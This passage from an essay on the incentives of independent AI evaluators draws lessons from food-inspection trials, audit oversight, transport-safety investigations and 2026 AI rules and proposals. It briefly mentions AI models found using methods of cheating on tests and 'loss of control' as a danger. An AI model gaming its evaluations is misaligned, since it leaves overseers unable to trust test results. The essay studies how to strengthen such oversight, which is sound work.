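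A funder can also reduce V, the credit for a routine report, by changing what it rewards. Kovacic and Hyman propose that agencies set aside a budget for long-term investment and evaluate projects after they end. Their example is Consumer Sentinel, a complaint database that the US Federal Trade Commission built in the 1990s. It earned few headlines but helped staff spot frauds quickly. An AI institute could invest in a searchable archive of old test records, so that when staff discover a new method of cheating in one test, they can check all the others for it. A weak evaluator could use "investment" as an excuse for producing nothing, which is why the later evaluation matters.

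### Peer review and public grades in King County

Incentives do not help inspectors who fail to recognise a problem. In 2014 King County, Washington, began a randomised trial of peer review among its food inspectors. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes how half the inspectors spent one day a week for four months visiting restaurants with a colleague. The two scored each restaurant independently and then compared their results. Pairs disagreed about major violations in 60% of these inspections.

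The county used these disagreements to write clearer guidance and train the inspectors. The programme led participating inspectors to detect 17% to 19% more violations than non-participants and made their results more consistent. Ho attributes the increase mainly to inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone. The inspectors also learned from each other. One inspector with 18 years' experience always asked delicatessen managers to take apart their meat slicers, because the inside can be filthy when the outside looks spotless. The year before, an uncleaned slicer had contributed to a salmonella outbreak.

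In the worked example, this raises d, the added chance of finding a risk by searching. The trial is good evidence that peer review can make inspectors record more violations, although some of the extra ones may have been minor. As in Gujarat, the researchers tested a package, so the training may have mattered as much as the paired visits.

Two AI evaluators could do something similar by testing the same model separately and comparing notes before either wrote a report. One might have tried a tool the other hadn't considered. But evaluators who train together and follow the same guidance may come to miss the same problems. Their results would then agree more often, and readers could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

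King County also tried publicity, with worse results. It required restaurants to display a rating based on their inspections, and introduced the ratings in phases so that researchers could measure the effect. A separate team of inspectors, whose findings the restaurants never saw, checked for risky practices. After 18 months the researchers found no appreciable effect on illness or on those practices. However, the county's own inspectors had become less willing to cite critical violations, which Ho and Elias concluded was a direct effect of the ratings.

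In the worked example, this looks like an increase in C. Once a citation can change the grade on a restaurant's door, the owner has more reason to dispute it, and the inspector has more reason to give a warning instead. A single public safety grade for each AI model could have the same effect on evaluators. Publicity about the flaws an evaluator missed should work differently, because it raises q and makes ignoring a flaw riskier for the evaluator. A government could therefore publish how evaluators performed on planted flaws without giving each model a single letter grade.

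### Inspecting the inspectors

American company auditors already face public inspection of their work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects firms that audit listed companies, re-examines a selection of their audits, and must publish a report on each firm.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied audits of the procedures that companies use to prevent errors in their accounts. When inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's work, the firm responded by criticising its clients' procedures more often. In particular, it criticised more of the clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that its auditors were detecting more real problems and not merely being cautious. The firm also charged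 higher fees. Earlier studies had generally found little evidence that inspection improved American audits, so the case that it does is moderate.

Evidence from abroad strengthens that case. Some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses, and their clients manipulated their profits less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but those differences could explain the results only if they appeared at about the same time as the inspections.

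Inspection also produced some symbolic work. *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) drew on 55 surveys and 20 interviews with auditors. The auditors thought inspection had improved their work, but described excessive documentation and a box-ticking approach that left less room for critical thought. Inspection raises q, the chance that a miss is discovered, but a completed checklist can reduce B, the blame for it. Suppose q rises from 20% to 40%, while B falls from 10 to 4 because the auditor followed the approved steps. The expected blame, qB, then falls from 2 to 1.6, so the auditor has less reason to search.

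The inspector can also become more lenient. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, formerly a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubted that audits could have improved so quickly. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge findings confidentially before the PCAOB publishes them.

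Kramer accepted that any explanation was speculative, and the published reports can't show which one is right. He suggested that the firms' clients and Congress ask which findings had disappeared between the draft and final reports. The same question would be useful for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. If this body published how many findings it had changed or dropped after complaints, outsiders would notice any pressure on it sooner.

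### What happens after a finding

The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they feared penalties. When a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or an order to cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants only slightly above the limit. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

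AI evaluators are mostly not backed by such a regulator. The Belfer Center study found no adequate public response to 86% of significant findings. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, based on those in industries such as transport, pharmaceuticals and finance.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It cannot make rules or punish anyone, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. An agency that certified an aircraft has a reason not to discover that it did so carelessly. The NTSB does not certify aircraft, so it has less to lose by finding the mistake.

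The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its recommendations and tracks what happens to them. When it sends one to the transport department, the department has 90 days by law to reply in writing, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and, if it refuses, why. The NTSB then rates the response as acceptable or unacceptable. Courts cannot use NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions.

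The equivalent for AI would be a duty to act or explain. A developer that received a serious finding would have to publish, by a fixed date, what it planned to do or why it disagreed. The evaluator would test the fix before anyone marked the finding closed. This would raise R, because a finding would have a visible result, and lower C, because the developer would have to put its objections in writing instead of quietly ending the relationship. Where publishing a flaw would help attackers, the register could list only its severity and the deadline until the developer had fixed it.

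A duty to explain can become symbolic if companies reply on time but change nothing. For decades, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended automatic systems to prevent train collisions, but Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. Evaluators might also start recommending small changes that developers are likely to accept, especially if funders judge evaluators by the share of recommendations accepted. Recording how serious each finding was would make this easier to spot.

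An independent investigator could also examine AI accidents. The British institute chose METR to review its own summer incident, but a public investigator with its own legal powers would not need an invitation. It would have to keep skilled staff between accidents, and a government that had seen no recent disasters might cut its funding.

### Legal access and secrets

None of these designs works if a developer can refuse to let the evaluator test a model. To remove the threat of exclusion, a law would have to guarantee at least the following:

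- access to models before release and to those that the developer uses only internally, including versions without safeguards;
- enough time, counted from the day the access actually works;
- access to the next model after an unwelcome report on the last one;
- the right to publish conclusions, once the developer has had a chance to correct factual errors;
- a test of the final version, so that a late change does not make the report out of date.

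Such a law would reduce C, because evaluators would not have to protect a relationship to keep working. It would also raise d by letting them use better methods. But a legal minimum can become the most that anyone offers. If a law did not mention the kind of help that OpenAI now gives evaluators voluntarily, a resentful developer could withdraw it and still comply.

The usual objection to giving auditors more access is that more information will leak. To limit this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise it for the auditors. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public a redacted version.

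These measures deal with a real danger, but they also make mistakes harder to expose. If three people have seen the evidence, only those three can notice that the report misread it. Random repeat checks by a second team with the same clearance would restore some of the pressure to read it accurately. Auditors would also have to check whether an AI summary had left out what they were looking for, particularly if the developer supplied the model that wrote it.

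### Rules and proposals in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement for these models. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The power to demand access should lower C for the AI Office's own staff. It should lower C less for the independent evaluators under the code, because the developer still appoints them.

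Evaluators in Britain still rely on permission. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). Until a law changes this, C will remain high whenever the AI Security Institute reports something that a developer or the White House dislikes.

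Some American states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, though the details are still developing, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Incident reports can raise q because they may reveal what an earlier evaluation missed, but they depend on the developer to notice the incident and report it honestly.

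Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three federal bills, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Findings have consequences when evaluators can block a model, which should raise R. That power could also make evaluators more cautious, as public ratings did in King County, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake would contest every serious result. A regulator that had approved a model would, like an aircraft certifier, have a reason not to discover its own mistake later. Having a separate body investigate incidents after release would reduce that problem.

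Deadlines can weaken such laws too. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed framework that would make American government testing mandatory before a model's release but would not let the testers block it. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed testing centre would provide little protection, however good its methods were.

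Some developers have asked for rules of this kind. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers' offices and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

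Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that a leading company may be helping to write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. This suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford audits and legal advice that a small company cannot. However, a power to block training would also bind Anthropic, and a rule is not bad merely because a company it regulates asked for it.

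Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. It also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. But a developer that engages its own evaluator can still choose a lenient one. Placing evaluators inside developers' offices could raise d, because they would see more, but they would also work every day beside the people they were judging. Rotating evaluators regularly and having an outside body choose their replacements would partly answer the capture objection.

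Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the developers choose and pay those auditors without safeguards, the arrangement will be much like the one in Gujarat before the experiment. The government could improve it without an act of Congress by requiring, in its own contracts with developers, that a second team have access to a random fifth of the tests.
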